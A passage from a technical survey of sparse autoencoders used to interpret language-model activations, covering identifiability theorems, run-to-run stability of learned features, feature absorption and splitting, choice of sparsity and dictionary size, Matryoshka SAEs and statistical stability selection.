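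Charles O'Neill and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result. When features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once, an encoder that applies one linear map and then a nonlinearity to each entry cannot recover all sparse codes exactly, even when a solver could. The theorem concerns exact recovery, so on its own it does not establish how large the errors are in practice.

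Shi and colleagues review results showing that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k² to read every combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy, whereas sparse optimisation needs only about k log(K/k). For k = 40 and K = 4,096, ignoring constants, these are 1,600 and 185 dimensions. A layer with 768 dimensions lies between the two, so sparse optimisation might succeed there and a linear map might fail. This comparison is rough because the k² requirement is a worst-case result, was proved for smaller k than this, and does not account for an activation rule.

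Cui and colleagues also prove that if the features are so rare that practically every input contains at most one, the simplified SAE recovers them, and with the right number of atoms the solution is unique. But the proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, or 1,536 when d is 768, so the result does not apply to a dictionary of 4,096 true features. Real SAEs also need many active atoms per input, which conflicts with the assumption that features are so rare. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight to reconstruction errors in the more polysemantic coordinates. This may reduce interference, but it makes the solution depend on the coordinate system again.

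Siyu Chen and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training, using an algorithm that adjusts the encoder's biases so that atoms are active on a suitable share of inputs. They prove that the algorithm recovers every feature if the activations follow their statistical model. Shi and colleagues stress that applying such a theorem to a real network requires evidence that its assumptions hold, or a proof that violating them does little harm, but a recognisable description of a feature provides neither.

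### Stable atoms and stable codes

The near-identifiability condition of Nelson and colleagues, which requires two training runs to agree, can now be written in symbols. If f₁ and f₂ are the encoders of two SAEs and W₁ and W₂ their dictionaries, there must be a matrix Π that only reorders entries and changes their signs, such that

‖f₁(x) − Πf₂(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every activation x, and ‖W₁ − W₂Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_W.

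The condition does not specify how small the two distances must be, so it is informative only together with values for them.

Earlier work on stability mostly compared atoms. Nelson and colleagues prove that this is not enough, because two SAEs can have identical dictionaries, reconstruct equally well and still produce different codes. A small version of their construction has four atoms in a plane and k = 2:

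(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, and also 0.75 times the sum of the last two. An encoder that always used the first pair and another that always used the second would both reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, but they would never have an active atom in common. The dictionary is artificial because all its atoms lie in a k-dimensional space. The theorem therefore shows why researchers have to compare codes, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries fail in this way.

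To rule out such failures, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property. The inequality no longer has to hold for every set of 2k atoms, but only for the sets that occur in the data. To form such a set S, take two independent inputs and combine the atoms active on either of them. If W_S contains just these atoms, the eigenvalues λᵢ of W_SᵀW_S should all be close to 1. Their average squared deviation is

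R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)² = (1/|S|) Σ (wᵢᵀwⱼ)²,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S. R is thus the total squared overlap of an atom with the others in the set, averaged over the atoms. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions it would be 79/768, or about 0.10, which gives a useful reference point for trained dictionaries.

The main theorem assumes that both SAEs satisfy this approximate isometry condition and reconstruct almost every activation to within ε. For each atom, there must also be two active sets that share only that atom, and the codes on each active set must vary in all k directions. If ε is small enough, the atoms and codes of the two SAEs differ by distances that shrink to zero as ε does. As in the example of the intersecting planes, the proof matches each k-dimensional patch of one SAE with a patch of the other, then identifies single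 atoms from the intersections. Unlike the theorem of Peng and colleagues, this theorem does not require every combination of atoms to occur.

The error does have to be very small. The theorem requires

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)),

where ζ measures how varied the codes are, and α depends on δ and is at most 1. The experiments used activations scaled to length one. In the most favourable case δ is then 0 and α and ζ are about 1, so for k = 40 the limit is 0.0066. The most accurate SAE in the experiments on a language model had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.38, nearly 60 times the limit. The theorem describes what would make an SAE identifiable, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the SAEs trained on real activations are.

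After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that one assumption was too weak. The original proof took a varied batch of inputs with the same active set in one SAE, but these inputs also need to share an active set in the other. A stronger assumption about the variety of the codes repaired the proof. They also found that two other assumptions were unnecessary for the final bounds.

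### A more identifiable architecture

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a standard TopK SAE:

1. The activation rule keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including their signs. This removes the need for pairs of opposite atoms, which have the highest possible coherence.
2. Training adds 0.1 times an estimate of R to the loss. For each input, S consists of the 2k atoms whose entries are largest before the activation rule, because these are the atoms most likely to be confused.
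3. The encoder takes five steps instead of one. Starting from z = 0, each step replaces z by the signed TopK of Hz + E(x − b), where H is a learned matrix through which active atoms can correct one another. The design follows Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun, who in 2010 trained a network to imitate an iterative solver.

They then trained several SAEs from different seeds, each with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, and matched atoms one to one between each pair of runs. In the table, similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. Overlap is the number of matched atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs. Code error is the distance between the matched codes relative to their average length. The synthetic activations are exact sums of 40 random directions out of 4,096, and the real ones come from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Each row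 adds one change to the row above it.

| Data and SAE | Squared error | Similarity of atoms | Overlap of active atoms | Code error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.882 |
| Synthetic, signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.557 |
| Synthetic, with isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.558 |
| Synthetic, with five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.020 |
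| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia, signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| Pythia, with isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia, with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

The full model is almost perfectly stable on the synthetic data. For random directions like these, the coherence guarantee covers three active atoms, but the runs agree with 40 active atoms, so the guarantee's condition is far from necessary. Part of the gain over TopK was to be expected, because half of the synthetic code entries are negative and an SAE with non-negative codes would need 8,192 atoms to represent both signs of every feature. The full model's overlap fell to 0.873 when the true directions formed clusters, which made them harder to tell apart.

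On Pythia, the full model was slightly less stable than TopK, both in its atoms and in which of them were active, although its code error was lower. Its overlap of 0.375 means that two runs shared about 22 of the 40 active atoms, compared with 23 for TopK. The version that allows only negative codes was the most stable, with about 31 shared. The isometry penalty lowered R as intended, from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random directions, but agreement between runs fell. On DINOv2, a vision model, the version with the isometry penalty instead had the highest overlap, 0.585 against 0.519 for TopK, and the full model had the lowest, 0.356.

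To test whether the encoder was the problem, Nelson and colleagues also computed codes from the learned dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy solver that adds one atom at a time. For the signed TopK on synthetic data, this raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914. The atoms were therefore good enough, and the low overlap came from the one-step encoder, as the theory of encoders predicts. On Pythia, however, the same solver lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398, so a stronger solver doesn't always make codes more stable.

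Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability on real activations comes mainly from optimisation, since the five-step encoder reconstructs best but still gives different results across runs. They also mention that the SAEs may be too small. Another possible reason is that the activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case there is no exact code for the runs to converge on. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

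Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the differences in stability. All four versions trained on Pythia scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on SAEBench's sparse probing test.

### Where continuous rotation returns

The uniqueness theorems assume that each feature has its own direction, but some features seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it either into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together.

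If points are evenly distributed on a circle around the origin, the squares of their two coordinates always add up to the same number, so the coordinates depend on each other however we rotate the axes. This makes the circle irreducible. The kurtosis is 1.5 in every direction, and neither varimax nor ICA could single out a pair of axes, even though the data are far from Gaussian. This is consistent with Maxwell's theorem, which applies only to independent variables.

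Sparse coding does not solve the problem either. Suppose the circle has radius one, K atoms are evenly spaced around it, and each code may use one atom with a non-negative coefficient. A point at an angle φ from the nearest atom leaves a squared error of sin²φ. Since φ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −π/K and π/K, the average squared error is

½ − (K/4π) sin(2π/K).

This is 0.087 for six atoms and 0.023 for twelve. The formula does not depend on the orientation of the atoms, so rotating them all by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. Rotating these activations leaves their distribution unchanged, and rotating the activations and atoms together leaves the codes unchanged, so a penalty on the codes cannot determine the orientation.

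Allowing two active atoms removes the error but not the ambiguity, because neighbouring atoms span the plane however they are rotated within it. The uniqueness theorems do not apply, because they require a spark of at least 5 for two active atoms, and any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3. If the dictionary has only two atoms for the circle and their codes may be negative, both are active on practically every point, so no intersection of planes can separate them.

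Comparing atoms from two runs would barely reveal this ambiguity, even if each run uses one active atom and the dictionaries differ by half the angle between neighbouring atoms, the largest possible difference.

| Atoms on the circle | Average squared error in each run | Cosine between matched atoms | Inputs on which matched atoms are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.087 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 12 | 0.023 | 0.97 | 50% |
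| 24 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 50% |

As the number of atoms grows, the two dictionaries look increasingly similar, but the runs still use different atoms on half of the inputs. This is a much more natural example of similar atoms producing different codes than the dictionary with four atoms in a plane.

Engels and colleagues found circles in the activations of language models. They grouped the atoms of an SAE by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked for irreducible shapes. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B for the days and months. They report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calculations such as which day comes a given number of days after another. They also explain why an SAE spreads many atoms around a circle. Two atoms could span the plane, but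 both would have to be active on nearly every point, and the sparsity penalty is lower when there are many atoms and fewer are active at a time.

Activations that lie on a circle can still determine the atoms. If activations for the days of the week fell on exactly seven points, seven atoms could reproduce them with one active atom each, and no other orientation would do as well. The ambiguity is complete only if activations fill the circle evenly. Real concepts will often be somewhere in between, with some orientations only slightly better than others, so two training runs could easily end at different orientations.

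Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the argument from circles to manifolds, meaning curved, low-dimensional shapes in general. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for ages, temperatures, colours and dates form such shapes. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This shows that the model can use intermediate points, but not that they occur in ordinary text.

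An SAE could represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of atoms that spans the space around it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, and prove that an ideal sparse solver achieves it if three conditions hold: such a group exists, the reconstruction error is low, and μ < 1/(2k − 1), where k is now the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The last is the coherence condition in a different form. But the theorem guarantees only that the atoms span the right space. For a circle, the group could be any two atoms in its plane whose overlap is less than ⅓, so the atoms can still rotate within the plane.

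The alternative is tiling, where each atom covers a small region of the manifold, like the atoms on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. The SAEs needed many more atoms than a manifold has dimensions, and the regions of different atoms overlapped. On the manifold of calendar years, some atoms responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so were active for one year in every ten. Each of these atoms could have a sensible description, but none represents the year on its own.

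Grouping such atoms afterwards is difficult. Bhalla and colleagues took three atoms each for colours, days and temperatures, and tested which similarity measures could regroup them. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed. Measures based on which atoms are active together worked better, including a statistical model that separates direct links between atoms from indirect ones. The test covered only nine atoms, but the failure of cosine similarity fits the geometry, because atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions even though they belong to the same feature.

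Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs are unstable partly because separate runs may tile the same manifold in different but equally valid ways. If they are right, the space that a group of atoms spans should vary less between runs than the individual atoms do.

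## How do the penalty and the dictionary size change the features?

Training a sparse dictionary requires choosing how heavily to penalise activity and how many atoms to allow. Each choice involves an assumption about how the true features behave, though researchers have mostly treated both as practical settings that trade accuracy for sparsity. Where an assumption is wrong, training produces features that differ from the true ones. This can happen even if every concept has one fixed direction, so it is separate from the problem of concepts that are represented as circles or other manifolds.

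### What the L1 penalty assumes

As in the earlier formula for perpendicular atoms, an L1 penalty lowers every active entry of the code by λ, an effect called shrinkage. For a single feature with strength a, the loss ½(a − z)² + λz has slope z − a + λ, so the best code is a − λ, or zero if a is below λ. (Objectives that leave out the ½ shrink the code by λ/2.) With λ = 0.5, a feature with strength 5 loses a tenth of its strength, one with strength 1 loses half, and one with strength 0.4 gets a code of zero.

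In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, William Dorrell measured shrinkage in an SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The SAE's training penalty corresponds to a λ of about 2.32. Along the active atoms, the reconstructions fell short by a median of 2.38, close to what the formula predicts.

The penalty also has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose we observe a, which is the true strength z plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and true strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean β. The most probable z then minimises (a − z)²/(2σ²) + z/β, which is the loss above with λ = σ²/β. Choosing λ therefore amounts to guessing how noisy the data are compared with the size of the features. TopK and JumpReLU leave the strength at a, but they also make assumptions: TopK assumes that no input contains more than k features, and JumpReLU's L0 penalty treats every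 additional feature as equally unlikely, whatever its strength.

All these rules penalize the use of an atom equally, whichever other atoms are active. This treats features as if they occurred independently, which they rarely do in language.

### A general concept and a special case

Suppose a specific concept c never occurs without a general concept p, as "labrador" never occurs without "dog". Suppose also that their directions are perpendicular unit vectors and that both concepts have strength 1 when present. One dictionary has an atom for each concept, while another keeps the atom for p but replaces the atom for c with the merged direction (p + c)/√2.

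| Input | Code with separate atoms | L1 | Code with merged atom | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p alone | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| p and c | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reproduce every input exactly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower with the merged atom. L0 also falls from 2 to 1. But the atom for p is now inactive whenever c is present. Someone who read its strongest examples would call it the "dog" feature and would not notice that it does not activate on labradors.

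Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They trained an SAE with four atoms on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned an atom that merged the two, and the atom for the more general feature stopped responding when the more specific one was present.

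Training can reach this solution gradually. If the second atom points along c + δp, scaled to length one, the L1 norm for an input with both concepts is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. (The proof that Chanin and colleagues give lets the merged atom grow longer than one, so in their version the cost falls to 1. The conclusion is the same.)

If c sometimes occurs without p, absorption is only partial, because the merged atom cannot reproduce c exactly. When 95% of c's occurrences involved p, the two atoms' codes on an input containing both features were 0.67 and 1.05, which matches the formula for δ = ⅓. How much is absorbed depends on the data and the penalty. With λ = 0.02, the loss in the example is lowest at δ ≈ ⅓ if 95% of c's occurrences involve p, but at δ ≈ 0.02 if only half do.

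### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, because it is a general concept with many special cases and reliable labels. They studied the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and trained a linear probe for each letter as the reference.

One atom in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it detects, was 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", where an atom for variants of "short" was active instead. That atom's cosine with the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. After the researchers took the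 S direction out of the atom, removing the rest had no significant effect. This intervention is much stronger evidence than a list of examples because it shows that the model got the letter from an atom that anyone would label "short".

Chanin and colleagues then counted such cases by looking for words on which the probe was correct, every atom for the letter was inactive, and a single other atom that overlapped with the probe's direction had a much larger effect than the rest. They found absorption in all the SAEs they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs trained on two other models, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several atoms share the letter. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information to another token.

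### Splitting

Enlarging the dictionary can also remove the atom for a general concept. Suppose p always occurs with one of two special cases, c₁ or c₂, which are equally common. With one atom for this family, the best direction is p + ½c₁ + ½c₂, scaled to length one. It responds to the whole family but leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained. With two atoms, p + c₁ and p + c₂ reproduce everything, each with one active atom, and no atom for p remains. Bricken and colleagues found an example of this effect, called feature splitting, in which a small SAE had one feature for base64 text and a larger one had separate features for base64 letters, base64 digits and base64-encoded ASCII text.

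Splitting is less harmful than absorption if the parts are easy to find. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one atom for words starting with a lowercase l and another for words starting with a capital L. A probe that used both detected the letter much better than either atom alone. Absorption leaves a feature that looks complete but has exceptions, which are scattered over many other atoms.

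### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell showed that absorption and splitting follow from a more general condition, which needs no assumptions about how the data arose. He considers an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty, non-negative codes and atoms of length one. If some small change to the codes lowered the loss, the dictionary would not be optimal. Ruling out changes to one feature's code that combine the codes of the others gives the following condition. For every atom d, there must be non-negative weights yᵢ that add up to 1, placed only on inputs where d is inactive, such that

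Σᵢ yᵢ zᵢⱼ / mean(zⱼ) = 1 − cos(w_d, wⱼ) for every other atom j.

Here mean(zⱼ) is the average code of atom j over all inputs. The condition requires that while one feature is off, the others still vary over a wide enough range. For two perpendicular atoms the right side is 1, so there must be some input where the first is inactive and the second is at least as active as it is on average. Independent sparse features easily meet this condition.

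A feature that is active only when another is active cannot satisfy the condition. If c never occurs without p, its code is zero on every input where p is off, so the left side is zero. The cosine would then have to be 1, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains separate atoms for "dog" and "labrador", each active exactly when its concept is present. The merged dictionary satisfies the condition because its two atoms are never active together. If 5% of inputs contain c, the merged atom reaches 20 times its average while the atom for p is off, and the condition requires only 0.29.

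A second condition concerns concepts that have no atom in the dictionary. If a dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" atom must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two concepts are perpendicular. In the same way, the single atom for the family above included some of c₁ and c₂.

Sun and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs on Gemma 2 represent features that are active on many inputs with pairs of atoms pointing in opposite directions. The same theory explains why. Suppose the data vary along one line and λ is small. The total L1 norm is then the sum of the distances from the bias b, which is smallest when b is the median. If the variable takes its minimum value on more than half of the inputs, the median is that minimum, and one atom is enough. Otherwise there are data on both sides of b, and non-negative codes need an atom for each side. The pair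 reflects the non-negativity requirement more than anything in the network, and it disappears when codes may be negative.

With more dimensions and unlimited atoms, splitting continues until no input uses more than one atom, as in the copies of the data that Bach and colleagues described. But the dictionary does not always need a separate atom for every input. Dorrell proves that it needs only enough rays from b to pass through every activation further than λ from b. For small λ, b is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. When he gave a dictionary 30 atoms for cross-shaped data, only four became active, one for each arm. Splitting stops once the remaining error on every input is at most λ, so the penalty also sets how finely a very large dictionary divides the data.

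### Testing the conditions on a real SAE

Dorrell tested the condition on the GPT-2 SAE using 65,024 tokens of web text similar to its training data. None of the roughly 14 million pairs of reasonably active features violated the condition. He then applied the same SAE, unchanged, to activations from other layers.

| Layer | Variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
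| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

In every violation, one feature was active only when another was. Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One feature responds to foreign words in English text, so on French Wikipedia it was active nearly everywhere, including wherever certain grammatical features were active. In the original web text, the grammatical features had almost always been active without it.

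The test is rather lenient. A pair can pass if the special feature is active alone on just one token, and layer 10 produced only three violations even though the SAE had stopped reconstructing its activations. The condition also describes an ideal dictionary, whereas an SAE has a one-step encoder. Still, we would expect the perfect result on familiar data if training removes strict hierarchies, so their absence from an SAE is not evidence that the network lacks them.

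### When L0 is wrong

Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that this comparison can favour the wrong features. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone on 20% of inputs and together on 40%, while the code may use only one atom for each input. With the true directions as atoms, the average squared error is 0.40, because the code misses one feature when both are present. Turning one of the atoms 38° towards the other lowers the error to 0.09, so the comparison would favour the wrong dictionary even with more data.

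A larger experiment used data generated from 50 perpendicular features, with about 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. With an L0 of 5, every atom mixed its own feature with positive amounts of features that tended to occur with it and negative amounts of those that tended not to. This SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary restricted to the same L0. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures but left many atoms correct. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 late in training did not fully repair the SAE, but lowering it from 20 to 11 worked well.

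No one knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary. They averaged the absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms, because atoms that contain parts of the same features overlap. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would make them too sparse.

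Good evidence shows that a very low L0 does damage, but 200 is a much less certain target. On one Gemma layer, the average cosine hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. Chanin and colleagues had earlier found the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. There may also be no single correct L0, since at 750 some atoms in a Gemma SAE seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

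### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary can capture information that a smaller one misses, as well as splitting general features into finer ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar atoms already there, while others added information that improved the reconstruction. They also trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first and found that many atoms were combinations of simpler ones. An atom for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". They conclude that SAEs do not provide a complete list of indivisible features, and suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

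The finding that small dictionaries are incomplete is hard to dispute. Whether the features of large ones are indivisible is less settled, because a merged atom such as (p + c)/√2 can be decomposed even if p and c cannot. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that larger dictionaries should recover more of a fixed set of features. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

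Some general features also disappeared and came back. The table shows how often the best atom for "starts with a" was active on words with four different beginnings.

| Atoms | Active per input (k) | ah– | ab– | ap– | as– |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 atoms, separate atoms for ab-, ap- and as- absorb most of the general feature. The largest SAE also has atoms for those beginnings, but its general atom is active on nearly all the words. The table alone doesn't show whether the number of atoms or the larger k restored the feature. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, the loss at intermediate sizes disappeared, so the limit on active atoms seems to have been the main cause. This fits the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

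It also suggests that an L1 penalty and TopK behave differently in very large dictionaries. An L1 penalty favours merged atoms however large the dictionary is. TopK does not penalise the size of the code, so a separate atom for p adds no penalty as long as the code stays within k active atoms. And if the strengths of p and c vary separately, no single merged atom can fit every combination, so keeping two atoms can lower the reconstruction error. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, so we don't yet know whether the same result holds in the residual stream.

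Enlarging the dictionary does not remove all of the reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the error of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. In the middle layers of Gemma, the remainder stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew at fixed L0, but it fell when L0 rose. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

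### Activation rules and the shape of concepts

The activation rule also restricts which concepts an atom can detect. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derived this in *Projecting Assumptions* from the set of activations that make each atom active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, an atom is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold. These activations fill one side of a flat boundary, so the rule suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. With TopK, the atom must be among the k most active. Apart from the effect of biases, scaling up an activation does not change this ranking, so TopK suits concepts that differ in direction.

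TopK can isolate some concepts that a ReLU atom cannot. For example, three concepts might lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°, with length 1 for the outer two and 0.8 for the middle one. The line between the outer two crosses the middle direction at a distance of 0.87, so the middle concept lies inside the triangle they form with the origin, which represents inputs with no concept. Any straight boundary with the middle concept on its active side also has at least one corner of the triangle on that side, so a ReLU atom cannot isolate the middle concept. TopK with k = 1 can, because the middle atom gives the largest value, 0.80 compared with 0.69 for its neighbours. A threshold can separate a strong version of a concept from a weak one along the same direction, but TopK cannot.

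TopK also assumes that all concepts need the same number of atoms, which does not suit a mixture of lines and circles. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no single design suits every kind of concept. They propose an SAE called SpaDE for concepts that need curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and report that it finds some of these concepts that the usual designs miss. But choosing between designs requires knowing something about the shape of the concepts beforehand.

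### Possible remedies

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested dictionaries of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. The first m₁ atoms must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The researcher can fix the sizes or draw them at random for each batch.

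In the example with p and c, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the atom for p. If that atom is inactive when c is present, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its error term ½‖x − x̂‖² is 1 instead of 0.5. Full absorption still reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59λ, but this outweighs the extra error only if λ is above 0.85, which is very high for features of strength 1. This protection against absorption requires p to belong to a smaller dictionary than c. If the sizes are fixed and both atoms enter at the same step, nothing stops one from absorbing the other.

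*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs are usually among the best at sparse probing and at removing targeted concepts, and that they continue to perform well as dictionaries grow. It adds that nesting does not guarantee that an SAE will learn the same features at a different sparsity or in another run. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead changes the encoder to use matching pursuit, a greedy solver closely related to the one Nelson and colleagues tested.

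Another approach is to choose the settings that give the shortest description of the data. Naming one of 4,096 atoms takes 12 bits, so naming 40 of them takes 480, ignoring their strengths. With 65,536 atoms, each name takes 16 bits, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it needs fewer than 30 atoms for the same accuracy. Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) chose the size and L0 of SAEs this way. The method discourages endless splitting, but this simple count would still favour absorption, because naming one merged atom takes fewer bits than naming two. A better description would use the fact that c implies p, so p would need no extra bits once c is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that the method compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it cannot select L0 for a dictionary of a given size.

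Sewoong Lee and colleagues (2025) let L0 vary by input, adding atoms until the code has about the same norm as the activation. This works if the active atoms are nearly perpendicular. The method still has a training parameter to choose and tends to give a much higher L0 than most researchers use. JumpReLU may be a simpler solution, at least with the training method that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took from Anthropic. In their artificial data, many different penalties led to an L0 close to the true one.

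### What overcompleteness adds

Sparse PCA has some of the same problems with choosing λ and the number of components. In the four-variable example, too strict a limit removed one of two correlated variables, and Rohe and Zeng's factor for probability and statistics split in two when they asked for more factors. Held-out data can help to choose the number of components in sparse PCA, but they are less helpful for an SAE whose L0 is too low, because the wrong atoms then fit both the training data and new data better than the right ones.

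In PCA, and in sparse methods that find one component at a time, adding a component leaves the earlier ones unchanged. But once a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, additional atoms mostly make the codes sparser, often by representing combinations of features that occur together, and the existing atoms change as a result. A researcher who doubles the size of an SAE may therefore find that a familiar feature no longer activates on some inputs it used to, or has disappeared. Matryoshka SAEs restore part of PCA's ordering because the first atoms must reconstruct the activations without the later ones, but the researcher has to choose how many atoms go in each nested group.

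## Do the same features return when the method is run again?

Nelson and colleagues' training runs showed that features can change even when the penalty, dictionary size and data stay the same. Statisticians met a similar problem when they began using algorithms to choose variables, because a slightly different sample often led to a different choice. They responded by refitting the model many times and counting how often each variable was chosen.

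### Refitting on part of the data

The bootstrap draws n observations with replacement from the n available, refits the model and repeats. Francis Bach, in *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (2009), keeps only the variables that every refit selects. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a more flexible rule:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
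2. Run the selection method on them and note which variables it selects.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Keep the variables whose share of selections reaches a threshold π.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend 100 repetitions and a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014). If there are d variables and each half-sample selects q of them on average, the expected number of wrong selections is at most

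q² / ((2π − 1)d).

In the gene-expression example of Zou and colleagues, a component used about 400 of 16,063 genes. With q = 400 and π = 0.9, the bound is about 12 wrong genes. The proof assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful for genes because many of them vary together. In *Variable selection with error control* (2011), Shah and Samworth draw the half-samples in pairs, where the two halves of each pair share no observations, and show that the bound then holds for any number of pairs, even one.

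Counting selections is harder for components than for regression coefficients, because components have no fixed order. In the four-variable example, the first component is whichever pair has the higher correlation in a given half-sample, so variables one and two belong to it about half the time, and no variable reaches a threshold of 0.6. *Variable Selection in the Regularized Simultaneous Component Analysis Method* avoids this by matching the components from its 100 half-samples to a common reference before counting, using Tucker's congruence coefficient (the cosine similarity of two loading vectors). Matching does not help if the penalty is so strong that a component keeps only one of two correlated variables. If that choice is random, each variable is selected half the time and stability selection rejects both, although the component they measure is present in every sample.

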